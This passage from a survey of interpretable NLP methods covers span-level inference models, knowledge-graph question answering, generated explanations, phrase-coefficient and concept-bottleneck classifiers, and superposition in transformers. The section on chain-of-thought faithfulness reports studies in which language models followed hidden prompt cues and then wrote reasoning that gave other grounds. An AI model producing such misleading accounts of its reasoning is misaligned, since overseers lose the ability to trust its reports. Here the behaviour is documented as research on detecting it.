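In one example, the premise is "the man in the black wetsuit is walking out of the water", and the hypothesis is "a man in a wetsuit walks out of the water carrying a surfboard". The spans are "a man", "in a wetsuit", "walks out of the water" and "carrying a surfboard". The model labels only the last span neutral, so the answer is neutral, and the reader knows that the surfboard is the reason.

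SNLI has labels for whole pairs but not for spans, so the rules also guide the training. Each span gets a "neutral" score between 0 and 1, and part of the loss is

(highest score − y)²

where y is 1 for a neutral pair and 0 for an entailed one. If the four spans score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and the pair is neutral, this part of the loss is 0.16, and training raises the 0.6. If the pair is entailed, the same scores give 0.36, and training lowers the 0.6. "Contradiction" scores learn in the same way. Pairs with the label "contradiction" don't train the neutral scores at all, because a contradicted sentence may or may not have neutral parts.

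Stacey and colleagues' model scored 90.3% on SNLI, compared with 90.8% for an ordinary BERT. Earlier SNLI models with built-in logical rules had scored between 81.2% and 87.8%. When Stacey and colleagues used DeBERTa, a stronger encoder, and also trained on the words people had marked in e-SNLI, their model scored only 0.17 points below an ordinary DeBERTa.

The span labels were also mostly sensible, agreeing with the pair's label 85% of the time when the span contained all the words that people had marked. The program also tests combinations of neighbouring spans, and the model tended to rely on these longer combinations, which made its explanations vaguer. Hiding them in a tenth of the training examples raised the agreement to 88% and did not change accuracy on whole pairs.

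A reader can see each span's label and the rule that combines the labels, but not how BERT chose each label. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that BERT could still use a word such as "nobody" as a shortcut to "contradiction". But the span labels make some errors easier to find. In one case, the premise mentioned a tattooed basketball player without giving a gender, and the model labelled the span "a man" as entailed. An ordinary BERT gives only one label for the whole sentence pair, so a reader could not have seen that assumption.

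### Splitting the premise into facts

Spans work well for SNLI's short sentences but not for ANLI, where the premise is a paragraph. *Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms* (Stacey, Minervini and colleagues, 2023) therefore splits the premise instead. GPT-3 lists the facts in the premise, and DeBERTa compares each fact with the full hypothesis. If any fact contradicts the hypothesis, the answer is contradiction. Otherwise, the answer is entailment if any fact implies the whole hypothesis, and neutral if none does. The default was entailment when the hypothesis was split, since all its parts must be true, but it is neutral here because one fact from the premise can be enough to prove the whole hypothesis.

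One premise describes the *Ottawa Sun*, a newspaper that Toronto Sun Publishing bought in 1988 and Postmedia bought in 2015. The hypothesis dates the Toronto Sun purchase to the late nineties. The model labels the fact about 1988 a contradiction, so it answers "contradiction". An untrained version of the method, which used an ordinary NLI model to label the facts, gave the same answer but also wrongly labeled the fact about the 2015 purchase a contradiction. Both models would score the same on this example if only their final answers were checked.

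The table gives accuracy on the test pairs in percent. All the models in it learned from the dataset on which they were tested.

| Parts | Encoder | Test | Encoder alone | With labelled parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spans of the hypothesis | BERT-base | SNLI | 90.8 | 90.3 |
| Spans of the hypothesis | DeBERTa-base | ANLI | 58.5 | 53.0 |
| Sentences of the premise | DeBERTa-base | ANLI | 58.5 | 59.1 |
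| Facts from the premise | DeBERTa-base | ANLI | 58.5 | 60.7 |
| Spans of the hypothesis | DeBERTa-large | ANLI | 68.1 | 64.1 |
| Sentences of the premise | DeBERTa-large | ANLI | 68.1 | 67.5 |
| Facts from the premise | DeBERTa-large | ANLI | 68.1 | 67.7 |

With the smaller encoder, the fact model beat the opaque one by 2.2 points, but only with an extra fact supplied during testing. A stronger version of GPT-3 read the hypothesis and wrote this fact from the premise to help check it. Without it, the fact model scored 58.4%, the same as DeBERTa alone. The extra fact gathers the relevant information in one place, so GPT-3 has already done some of the reasoning, and nobody can inspect that reasoning. Stacey and colleagues did keep these facts out of the training data, so the classifier couldn't learn to infer the label from GPT-3's phrasing.

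Splitting the premise into sentences scored nearly as well and needs no second language model. This is arguably the better result for readability, although it divides an ANLI premise less finely, into about three sentences instead of nearly five facts.

The fact labels are also less reliable than the rules suggest. Stacey and colleagues checked 100 examples and found that in 21% of cases no single fact implied the whole hypothesis. Without GPT-3's extra fact, the share was 46%. The rules don't allow the model to combine two facts, so it often accepted one that only made the hypothesis likely. The fact model also did worse than DeBERTa-base on two of the three datasets it had not trained on. On RTE, an older inference test, it scored 80.8%, compared with 85.0% for DeBERTa-base. Even with the larger encoder, its score on ANLI is well below the 75% that Qwen3.8-27B reaches without training on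 the task.

### A weight for every span

Sun, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Explaining Structures Improve NLP Models*, reported that adding a readable layer on top of RoBERTa could even raise accuracy. The layer builds a vector for every span of consecutive tokens from RoBERTa's vectors for the span's first and last tokens. A text of n tokens has n(n + 1)/2 spans, so a sentence pair of 22 tokens has 253. A softmax gives each span a weight α, and the model predicts the label from the weighted sum of the span vectors. Training also rewards a high value of Σα², which favours a few large weights. This sum is 1 when a single span has all the weight and 0.25 when four spans share it equally.

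On SNLI, the layer raised RoBERTa-base's accuracy from 90.7% to 91.7% and RoBERTa-large's from 91.4% to 92.3%. With equal weights for all spans, the base model scored 90.8%, so most of its gain came from the learned weights.

The weights are part of the computation, and a reader can rank the spans by them. But they apply to RoBERTa's internal vectors, which mix information from many words. As with sparse attention, a high weight on "carrying a surfboard" need not mean that those three words decided the answer. Stacey's span model avoids this problem by hiding the rest of the hypothesis before BERT processes the span. Sun and colleagues present it as an advantage that their layer loses no information. This may be why accuracy doesn't suffer, but it also means that the layer doesn't restrict what information the model can use. Their result shows that a model can use span weights without losing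 accuracy, but not that the weights identify which words mattered.

### Commonsense from a graph of facts

ConceptNet stores knowledge as named links between pairs of concepts, such as a "has property" link from "ice" to "cold". Because the links have names, a model that reasons over them could show a reader the facts it used, including facts that the question doesn't state.

*KagNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) was one of the first models to reason in explicit steps on CommonsenseQA. It matches words in the question and in a possible answer to concepts in ConceptNet, collects the paths of up to three links that join a question concept to an answer concept, and discards about a third of these paths as implausible. A graph neural network updates each concept's vector using the vectors of its neighbours, and an LSTM turns each path into a vector. Attention weights determine how much each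 path counts, and a reader can look at the paths with the highest weights.

KagNet scored 58.9% on CommonsenseQA with BERT-large as its text encoder, compared with 56.7% for BERT-large alone. With RoBERTa, accuracy on the development set rose only from 77.47% to 77.56%. Lin and colleagues report that KagNet ignores words such as "not" when it builds its graph, so it can choose the opposite of the right answer.

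*QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) connected the text and the graph more closely. It added a node for the question and answer text, linked it to the concepts mentioned in that text, and used RoBERTa to score each concept's relevance. The nodes then exchanged information over five rounds. On questions with a negation, accuracy rose from 54.2% with RoBERTa alone to 58.8%, while KagNet brought no improvement. To explain an answer, Yasunaga and colleagues followed the highest attention weights through the graph. In one example, these weights led from the question to "elevator" and "basement", from both to "building", and from there to the answer, "office building".

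Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *GNN is a Counter?* that graph models that appear to follow a chain of reasoning may be doing something much simpler. They retrained KagNet, QA-GNN and a third graph model with a method that removes unnecessary weights. In all three, training could discard the part that processes the concepts' initial vectors with no loss of accuracy, so the graph networks evidently did not need information about whether a node stood for "elevator" or "crab". The part that encodes the types of links was much harder to remove.

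Wang and colleagues then built Graph Soft Counter, in which each link and each node holds a single number. A tiny network gives every link a number between 0 and 1, based only on its type and on whether its ends come from the question, the answer or elsewhere. The rest is addition. Suppose the graph has one question concept and one answer concept, and (leaving out links that start at the text node) the links have these numbers:

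- from the answer concept to the question concept, 0.3;
- from the question concept to the answer concept, 0.05;
- from the question concept to the text node, 0.1;
- from the answer concept to the text node, 0.2.

In the first round, each node adds up the values of the links that point to it, so the question concept gets 0.3 and the answer concept gets 0.05. In the second round, each link's value increases by the total of the node where it starts. The text node again adds up the links that point to it, which gives (0.1 + 0.3) + (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.65, the graph's score for the answer. The model adds RoBERTa's score to this and chooses the answer with the highest sum.

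Wang and colleagues also tried an even simpler version, which counts how often each type of link occurs and passes the counts to a small network. The table gives accuracy on 1,241 questions that Lin and colleagues set aside from the training data, because the official answers are not public.

| | Accuracy (%) | Gain over RoBERTa alone |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large alone | 68.7 | – |
| with KagNet | 69.0 | 0.3 |
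| with QA-GNN | 73.4 | 4.7 |
| with plain counts of links | 74.1 | 5.4 |
| with Graph Soft Counter | 74.5 | 5.8 |

The last three scores are too close to rank with confidence, but counting was clearly no worse than the complex networks. Guessing gives 20%, so RoBERTa alone accounts for 48.7 of the 54.5 points by which Graph Soft Counter beats guessing, or about 89%. The graph added about as much on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, where accuracy rose from 64.8% to 70.3%. It might have been expected to help more on CommonsenseQA, because those questions came from ConceptNet.

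Graph Soft Counter is much easier to interpret than its predecessors. It has four types of node and 38 types of link, which give at most 4 × 38 × 4 = 608 combinations of a link and the nodes at its two ends, so a table of 608 numbers describes everything the graph part has learned. However, the nine highest numbers may have no effect on which answer is chosen. They all belong to links between two concepts from the question, such as one that "desires" the other. If the program finds the same concepts in the question for every answer, these links add the same amount to every answer's score. Only links that involve the answer would then affect the choice, and their numbers are 0.31 or less.

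The simple model's performance also casts doubt on the paths that the complex models display. If counting types of links works as well, a path from "elevator" to "office building" may just be a plausible route through a densely linked graph. RoBERTa could have picked "office building" from the text for reasons that no path shows.

### Explanations in plain English

A written explanation can state any fact, including one that ConceptNet lacks. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected the human explanations in the CoS-E dataset. ERASER later used the words marked in this dataset. One question was why people couldn't understand a man after he got drunk, and the answer was "slurred speech". A worker explained, "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking."

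Rajani and colleagues used these explanations to train a two-part system called CAGE. GPT first reads a question and its possible answers, with the correct one unmarked, and writes an explanation of up to 20 tokens. BERT then reads the question and the explanation together with each answer and chooses an answer. On the development set of an early version of CommonsenseQA, which had three choices per question instead of five, CAGE scored 72.6% and BERT alone 63.8%. On the test set, CAGE scored 64.7%, about 10 points more than the best earlier model.

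Accuracy on the development set rose to 89.8% when human explanations replaced GPT's. Rajani and colleagues point out that the comparison is unfair, because the workers knew the right answer when they wrote, and 58% of their explanations contain it. BERT scored 84.5% with the human explanations even when it wasn't given the question. This suggests a weakness in CAGE too, since GPT may in effect choose the answer and write it into the explanation for BERT to copy. The explanation would then cause BERT's answer without revealing why GPT chose it. BERT can also ignore the explanation, because it receives the question as well.

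Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent both in *PINTO*. A language model with 20 billion weights, guided by seven examples in its prompt, writes a separate explanation for each possible answer as if that answer were right, so it can't reveal its choice by explaining only one. The researchers hoped it would find true facts to support the right answer and struggle to support the others. This model isn't fine-tuned on the task, so it also can't learn shortcuts from the training questions. A smaller model, with under a billion weights, then reads the question and the explanations and gives each answer a probability.

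To make the smaller model use the explanations, training sometimes hides them or replaces some of their words at random, and then rewards less confident answers. Normally the target is a probability of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest. With damaged explanations, the target becomes

(1 − ε) × normal target + ε × 1/n

where n is the number of answers and ε lies between 0 and 1. With five answers and an ε of 0.5, the target is 0.6 for the right answer and 0.1 for each of the others.

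Wang and colleagues report better accuracy on four question sets, including CommonsenseQA, and more faithful explanations than competing methods. But the right answer still has the highest target for every ε below 1, so the training teaches the model to be less sure without its explanations, but not to change its answer. The measure of faithfulness is also indirect because, like Treviso and Martins's test, it measures only how much an explanation helps another model predict the answer.

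In both CAGE and PINTO, a person can read the message that one model passes to the other, but cannot see how the first model produces it or how the second uses it.

### Is the stated reasoning the real reasoning?

Chain-of-thought prompting needs only one model. A user asks it to think step by step, and it writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the reasoning were faithful, people could read how even the most accurate language models reach their answers. The reasoning can influence the answer because the model takes its own earlier words as input. But the question is also in the input, so the answer need not depend on the reasoning.

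*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two experiments from 2023 that tested whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues found that models sometimes based their answer on a superficial cue in the prompt, then justified it on other grounds. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that models could still give the right answer. In those cases, the reasoning failed this basic test for an interpretable model. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that the results of such tests depend on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so faithfulness in one case does not guarantee it in another.

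Planted cues and inserted mistakes are arguably artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions and left the models' reasoning untouched. One sign of unfaithfulness it describes is giving the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked separately whether the second is longer than the first. If it argues differently each time, something other than the arguments probably determined the answer, such as a general tendency to say yes. A single pair could be an ordinary mistake, so a consistent pattern is stronger evidence. Models trained specifically to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not completely so.

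*Lie to Me* cites another comparison with a similar result, in which the reasoning models QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason this way. That experiment covered only one kind of hint, which suggested what answer the user wanted. Even a model that mentions every hint can leave out other things that influenced its answer. All these tests compare a model's outputs with each other, so they can catch unfaithful reasoning but can't prove that the rest is faithful.

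For some problems, a model can avoid the difficulty by translating the question into symbols and then using fixed rules to derive the answer. The derivation is faithful because it alone produces the answer, as in a natural-logic proof. The method also has much the same limit as those proofs, since open-ended questions often have no workable translation into symbols.

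## Small readable models built with the help of large ones, 2022 to 2026

Researchers can use a large model to build a much simpler one, such as a linear classifier or a short list of rules, instead of making the large model's own reasoning readable. In some of these designs, the large model helps only during training, so a person can follow every step the finished classifier takes from the words of the text to the answer. In others, a language model also helps make every prediction by answering questions such as "Does the review praise the food?" A readable formula combines the answers, but nobody can read how the model arrived at each one.

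### One coefficient per phrase

A linear classifier with a separate weight for every phrase has too few training examples, as does one with a weight for every word pair. In Financial Phrasebank, a collection of sentences from financial news, 91% of the three-word phrases in the training data occur only once.

Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, replaced the separate weights with a single weight vector that all phrases share. They called the model Emb-GAM, and later Aug-GAM and Aug-Linear. (A GAM, or generalised additive model, adds up a separate contribution from each input.) Training has four steps:

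1. Cut each text into short overlapping phrases, such as all its pairs of neighbouring words.
2. Run BERT on each phrase by itself to get a vector, φ.
3. Add up the vectors of all the phrases in the text.
4. Fit a linear classifier, with a weight vector w and a constant β, that predicts the label from this sum.

The classifier's score can be written in two ways:

β + w · Σ φ(phrase) = β + Σ w · φ(phrase)

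The right-hand side makes the model readable. For each phrase, w · φ is a single number, so a program can compute it once, store it in a table and then run without BERT. This works only because BERT processes each phrase separately. If it processed the whole sentence, each phrase's vector would also depend on the other words, and no phrase would have a fixed coefficient.

Suppose φ has two numbers instead of BERT's 768, w is (2, −1), β is 0.1, and the review is "The film is not bad":

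| Phrase | φ | Coefficient, w · φ |
|---|---|---|
| the film | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.0 |
| film is | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.1 |
| is not | (0.1, 0.6) | −0.4 |
| not bad | (0.7, 0.2) | 1.2 |

The coefficients add up to 0.9, and the constant brings the score to 1.0. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻¹·⁰), turns this into a 73% probability that the review is positive. In a real model trained on film reviews, "not bad" also had a positive coefficient, although "not" and "bad" each had a negative one.

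Sharing the weights also produces sensible coefficients for new phrases. Singh and colleagues trained a model on single words and two-word phrases, then used it to compute coefficients for three-word phrases such as "not very amusing". These coefficients had a rank correlation of 0.71 with people's ratings of the phrases, compared with 0.49 for a model that had learned a separate weight for each three-word phrase. But computing a new coefficient requires BERT, so a program that keeps only the table of coefficients has to skip any phrase that isn't in the table.

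### Accuracy and size

The journal version, *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2023), compares Emb-GAM with readable and opaque models on four datasets. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| | Financial news | Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | Film reviews (SST-2) | Emotions in tweets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model on phrase counts | 85.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 | 89.0 | 83.0 |
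| Emb-GAM | 92.8 | 81.6 | 86.9 | 89.5 | 87.7 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 98.0 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 93.6 | 92.9 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 39.6 | 82.7 | 90.5 | 45.1 | 64.5 |

Emb-GAM closed nearly half of the performance gap between phrase-count models and BERT. It also outperformed GPT-3, but that comparison is less informative because GPT-3 was not trained on these tasks.

Building Emb-GAM also depends heavily on an opaque classifier. In 2022 Singh and colleagues found that it improved results only when the embedding model had already been fine-tuned on the same task. The coefficients therefore contain much of what BERT learned from the labels, limited to what short phrases can capture. But Emb-GAM computes its predictions from these coefficients alone, so they are not a post-hoc explanation of BERT.

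For Financial Phrasebank, a table with a coefficient for every phrase of up to three words has about 75,000 entries, while BERT has 110 million weights. The table is too long to read in full, but a 20-word sentence uses at most 57 of the coefficients, and a reader can rank those by size.

An opaque model can also be used only for the texts on which the readable one has low confidence. Singh and colleagues used Emb-GAM for the half of the texts on which it was most confident and BERT for the rest. Accuracy was only about half a point lower on average than with BERT alone.

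### Trees and written rules

Singh and colleagues also used a language model to improve decision trees. An ordinary tree for text checks at each branch whether the text contains a certain phrase, and the training program picks the phrase that best separates the labels. Their version, Aug-Tree, then prompts GPT-3 for 100 similar phrases and discards any that make the separation worse. A branch that began with "good" might also match "fine", "solid" and "outstanding". Three doctoral students rated how well the added phrases matched the originals. The average ratings for the four datasets ranged from 4.2 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 1.3 for random pairings.

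The finished tree only checks for phrases and doesn't need GPT-3. But it is less accurate than Emb-GAM, and a single Aug-Tree was sometimes only slightly better than an ordinary tree. Combining many trees gave a more reliable gain, but a reader then has to follow all of them.

By 2026 a language model could write the whole classifier. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, describe CLIPPER, in which a language model writes one rule at a time as a short Python function. The surrounding program comes from SLIPPER, a rule learner from 1999. For spam detection, it works like this:

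1. Give every training message the same weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Draw up to 100 messages, favouring those with high weights, and ask the language model for a rule that picks out spam.
3. Run the rule on all the training messages. Call the total weight of the spam it matches p, and the total weight of the legitimate messages it matches q.
4. Give the rule a vote of α = ½ ln(p/q). (A tiny constant added to p and q prevents division by zero.)
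5. Multiply the weight of each matched spam message by e^(−α) and the weight of each matched legitimate message by e^α, rescale all the weights and return to step 2.

If p is 0.20 and q is 0.02, the rule's vote is 1.15. Step 5 changes both totals to about 0.063 before rescaling. The rule no longer separates the reweighted messages, so the next rule has to use a different pattern. The finished classifier adds the votes of the rules that match a message to a constant that favours "not spam", and classifies the message by the sign of the total.

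Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on two spam tasks and three sentiment tasks, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model. With 750 training examples, CLIPPER's average error was 16.4% and SLIPPER's was 26.0%, even though both could only test whether a text contained certain words. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the language model's background knowledge. When they replaced the names of columns and categories in tabular data with meaningless codes, CLIPPER's error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%, so the names evidently helped a little.

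Gemini might have seen some of the texts and labels during pretraining. On a dataset whose labels came out after Gemini's training ended, CLIPPER still did better than SLIPPER, but only by 6.9% to 8.4%.

CLIPPER also did much better than *RuleChef*, a 2026 system in which a language model writes a small set of rules and then revises them. On five types of banking query, CLIPPER's error fell to 8.0% with 200 training examples, while RuleChef's stayed between 35% and 40%, largely because its rules gave no label to about half of the queries. These comparisons show that CLIPPER is a good rule learner, but not how close it comes to an opaque model, whose error on spam and sentiment could be much lower than CLIPPER's 16.4%.

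### Concepts that GPT-4 measures

In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) kept using the large model at prediction time. In their Text Bottleneck Models, GPT-4 measures a list of concepts in each text, and a linear formula predicts the label from those measurements alone. Each concept has a question, a set of possible answers and a number for each answer. For "menu variety", a restaurant review that describes a wide choice gets +1, one that complains of a narrow choice gets −1, and one that doesn't mention the menu gets 0. GPT-4 also quotes the passage it based its answer on.

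GPT-4 proposes the concepts too. If the list so far has only "atmosphere" and "food quality", a three-star review that praises both but finds the menu limited has the same measurements (+1, +1) as a five-star review that praises everything. Any formula based on those measurements would predict the same rating for both. The program looks for texts like these, with similar measurements and large errors, and shows them to GPT-4, which might suggest "menu variety". The new concept stays if it improves the predictions on a sample of training texts by more than a set amount. The process runs for 30 rounds, so a model has at most 30 concepts.

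The table shows some of the results in percent. The sentiment column is an average over film reviews, product reviews and poems.

| | Sentiment | SNLI | News topics | Patent types | Fake news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (word counts) | 64.3 | 36.8 | 71.6 | 28.2 | 41.9 |
| Text Bottleneck Model | 89.6 | 86.4 | 86.0 | 46.4 | 75.5 |
| DeBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 82.5 | 51.2 | 91.2 | 48.8 | 84.6 |
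| GPT-4 with up to 10 examples | 84.0 | 86.8 | 90.8 | 47.4 | 84.2 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 90.0 | 86.4 | 90.4 | 60.4 | 95.0 |

On sentiment, the Text Bottleneck Model nearly matched the best opaque model. It scored 91.6% on Rotten Tomatoes, the same as fine-tuned GPT-3.5, whereas Emb-GAM was about 6 points behind BERT on that dataset. This difference is expected because the Text Bottleneck Model uses GPT-4 to score each concept from the whole review, while Emb-GAM's coefficients come from phrases of a few words.

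Most of the tests used only 250 texts, so a score near 90% has a standard error of about 2 points. The models also had only about 250 training examples, which is why DeBERTa did so badly on SNLI. BERT, an older model, gets about 91% after training on the full SNLI dataset.

Ludan and colleagues had students answer the same concept questions as GPT-4. GPT-4's answers matched the students' 89% of the time for the median restaurant concept, but only 55% for the median fake-news concept. One of the troublesome concepts was "fact checking", which GPT-4 judged without outside sources. A reader can at least find such a concept and delete it.

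Leakage, where a concept more or less restates the label, is harder to deal with because it improves the scores. On average, 15% of the concepts had this problem. Ludan and colleagues built five models for restaurant reviews, and the two most accurate both had leaking concepts, such as "overall restaurant quality". If GPT-4 in effect supplies the star rating and the formula passes it on, the formula is readable but explains very little.

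### Fewer questions and cheaper answers

Text Bottleneck Models measure up to 30 concepts in every text, which is expensive, so they were tested only on a small scale. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) and *ClinStructor* (2025) both criticise them for the expense and the small tests.

Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, describe QA-Emb, a method that turns a text into a vector of answers to yes-or-no questions. To reduce the computation required, they trained a single RoBERTa model to imitate a larger model's answers to 674 questions, all in one pass. It gave the same answer as the larger model 88.5% of the time, and predictions based on its answers were almost as good as those based on the larger model's. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) also describes a model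 trained to answer such questions. Using a smaller model solves the computation problem but leaves the readability problem, because its answers are no easier to trace than the larger model's.

Benara and colleagues mainly used QA-Emb to predict the brain activity of three people listening to stories. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and a statistical method selected the most useful. For one listener, 29 questions, including "Does the sentence describe a physical action?", predicted the activity slightly better than an older readable method with 985 features (correlations of 0.122 and 0.118). Across all three listeners, QA-Emb did 5% better than BERT and 7% worse than the best of several Llama models. A neuroscientist could read the 29 questions in a minute, which would be impossible with BERT's vectors.

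QA-Emb did much worse at search, which requires matching a query to the right document. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right document always comes first, was 0.45 with 2,000 questions. BM-25, a standard formula based on matching words, scored 0.77. The sparse sentence vectors of 2018 also did worse on tasks that required comparing two texts.

The answers can also be wrong. On one dataset, language models answered "Is the input about math research?" hardly better than chance, because the other texts came from fields such as chemistry and were also full of numbers and notation. In such a case, the feature doesn't measure the property named in its question, and anyone who trusts the question will misread the formula.

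Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, cut the list to ten yes-or-no features, which Claude Haiku 4.5 evaluates in a single call. After each round of training, Haiku receives the classifier's mistakes and a measure of how much accuracy falls without each feature, and it replaces the least useful ones. For emotions in online comments, it replaced "Presence of exclamation marks", which fits several emotions, with a feature about concrete threats, which points to anger.

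| | Word counts (%) | First ten features (%) | Evolved features (%) | Haiku asked directly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 80.0 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| Emotions, seven classes | 31.3 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| Credit risk | 62.3 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |

The readable classifier beat Haiku on two of the three tasks, but it had learned from 400 labelled examples while Haiku got none. The credit risk task was also a table of numbers converted to text, and Haiku classified about 80% of the borrowers as risky. On news topics, where Haiku did well without examples, the classifier with ten features scored more than 8 points lower than Haiku and barely better than word counts.

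Other recent work aims to choose better features or use fewer examples. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), language models compare texts in pairs and generate reasons, which a statistical model combines into features. This produced fewer, less repetitive features than established methods, with about the same accuracy. In *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026) classify a text by its similarity to each concept, which avoids training a separate model to measure the concepts.

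### Why sentiment is easier

Most of these successes are in classifying sentiment, topics and the like. Ludan and colleagues suggest that sentiment suits their design because it splits into parts that hardly affect each other. Good food raises a restaurant's rating whether or not the service is slow, so a formula can add their effects. In fake news detection, whether a claim is true may depend on when someone made it, and a sum of separate concepts can't represent that.

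Natural language inference depends on such interactions. Emb-GAM can't classify all four of the earlier asleep-and-awake pairs correctly if each phrase comes from only one of the two sentences. CLIPPER's rules could require one word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, but natural language inference would take an enormous number of such rules.

The Text Bottleneck Model's 86.4% on SNLI seems to contradict this. It is the only inference result among these designs, and it is one sentence pair out of 250 below GPT-4's own score. Ludan and colleagues describe two of the model's concepts, "hypothesis truthfulness" and "premise verification", as concerning only one of the sentences, and see them as a sign that the model had picked up the known shortcuts in SNLI. But classifiers that see only the hypothesis get 67% to 69%, so such shortcuts are unlikely to explain a score of 86.4%. GPT-4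 probably compared the two sentences while it was measuring a concept, since asking whether the hypothesis is true when the premise is also visible is almost the same as asking whether the premise entails it. GPT-4 would then have done the inference within a single concept, where readers can't inspect it.

The papers on Emb-GAM, CLIPPER, Text Bottleneck Models, QA-Emb and evolved features report no test on commonsense question answering. A fixed list of concepts would suit this task badly because its questions vary so much. "Food quality" applies to every restaurant review, but a question about catching water from a river has almost nothing in common with one about a drunk man's speech. A concept such as "the answer makes sense" would apply to every question, but judging it is the whole task and would require a language model.

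## Superposition and the first language models redesigned to be readable, 2022 to 2025

Language models can handle commonsense questions that a fixed list of rules or concepts can't cover. So from 2022, several research groups tried to make the language model itself readable by changing how a transformer computes.

The neurons in the feed-forward layers are the obvious parts of a language model to read. If each neuron stood for one property of the text, a person could label them all and follow the computation. Some neurons do stand for one property, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responds to cats' heads, paws and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons seem to be even more common in language models than in image classifiers.

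### Why training favours overlapping features

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. (A feature here is any property of the input that is useful to the network, such as a text being in German.) Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this at the AI company Anthropic with very small networks. Their simplest network receives a list of feature values, x, squeezes it into a shorter vector, h = Wx, and then tries to recover the list:

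x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Wᵀh measures how far h points in each of these directions, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′.

Suppose there are three equally important features but only two dimensions, and b is zero. Each feature is independently active (has the value 1) 1% of the time and is otherwise 0. The network could give two features a dimension each and drop the third. Its output for the third would then be off by 1 whenever that feature is active, for an average squared error of 0.01.

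Or it could keep all three, with their directions at 120 degrees to each other. Any two directions then overlap by −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. When only the first feature is active, the scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right. Errors arise only when two or more features are active together:

| Active features | Output | Squared error | Share of cases |
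|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 97.03% |
| One | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2.94% |
| Two | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.03% |
| Three | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.0001% |

The average error is about 0.00015, roughly 65 times lower than the error from dropping a feature. Training therefore rewards the overlap, and a rule that gave every feature its own dimension would raise the error to 0.01.

Overlapping the features gives a lower error than dropping one only because of the ReLU and because the features are rare. Without the ReLU, every active feature would also produce −0.5 for each of the other two, and the average error would be about 0.015, which is worse than dropping a feature. If each feature were active half the time, the average error would be 0.56 with overlap and at most 0.5 with one feature dropped.

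Most features of language are very rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people whose names probably appear less than once in a million tokens. A neuron for each such person would almost never activate. So the sparsity of the features makes the neurons hard to read, even though it ought to help a reader.

Another experiment used a network with five neurons for ten features. When the features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented a single feature. When they were active 5% to 8% of the time, the five neurons stored eight features and all five were polysemantic. A larger network with 40 neurons learned to compute the absolute values of 100 features in the same overlapping way, so superposition can affect calculation as well as storage.

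An L1 penalty on the neurons' activity removed superposition from these small networks but raised their loss. Elhage and colleagues expect the same in real language models and think the increase could be large, though they are cautious about how far the toy results generalise. The clearest support here from real models comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which looked for more than 100 features in seven language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and found many neurons in superposition in the early layers.

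### SoLU

In June 2022, three months before the toy-model paper, much the same team tried to discourage superposition by changing one step of the transformer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function, which turns each neuron's input into its output, with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax runs over all the neurons in a layer, so large values suppress small ones. For example, inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. A feature also loses most of its strength if it is spread over several neurons. A feature on one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but a feature of the same length spread over four neurons, (2, 2, 2, 2), becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of its original length.

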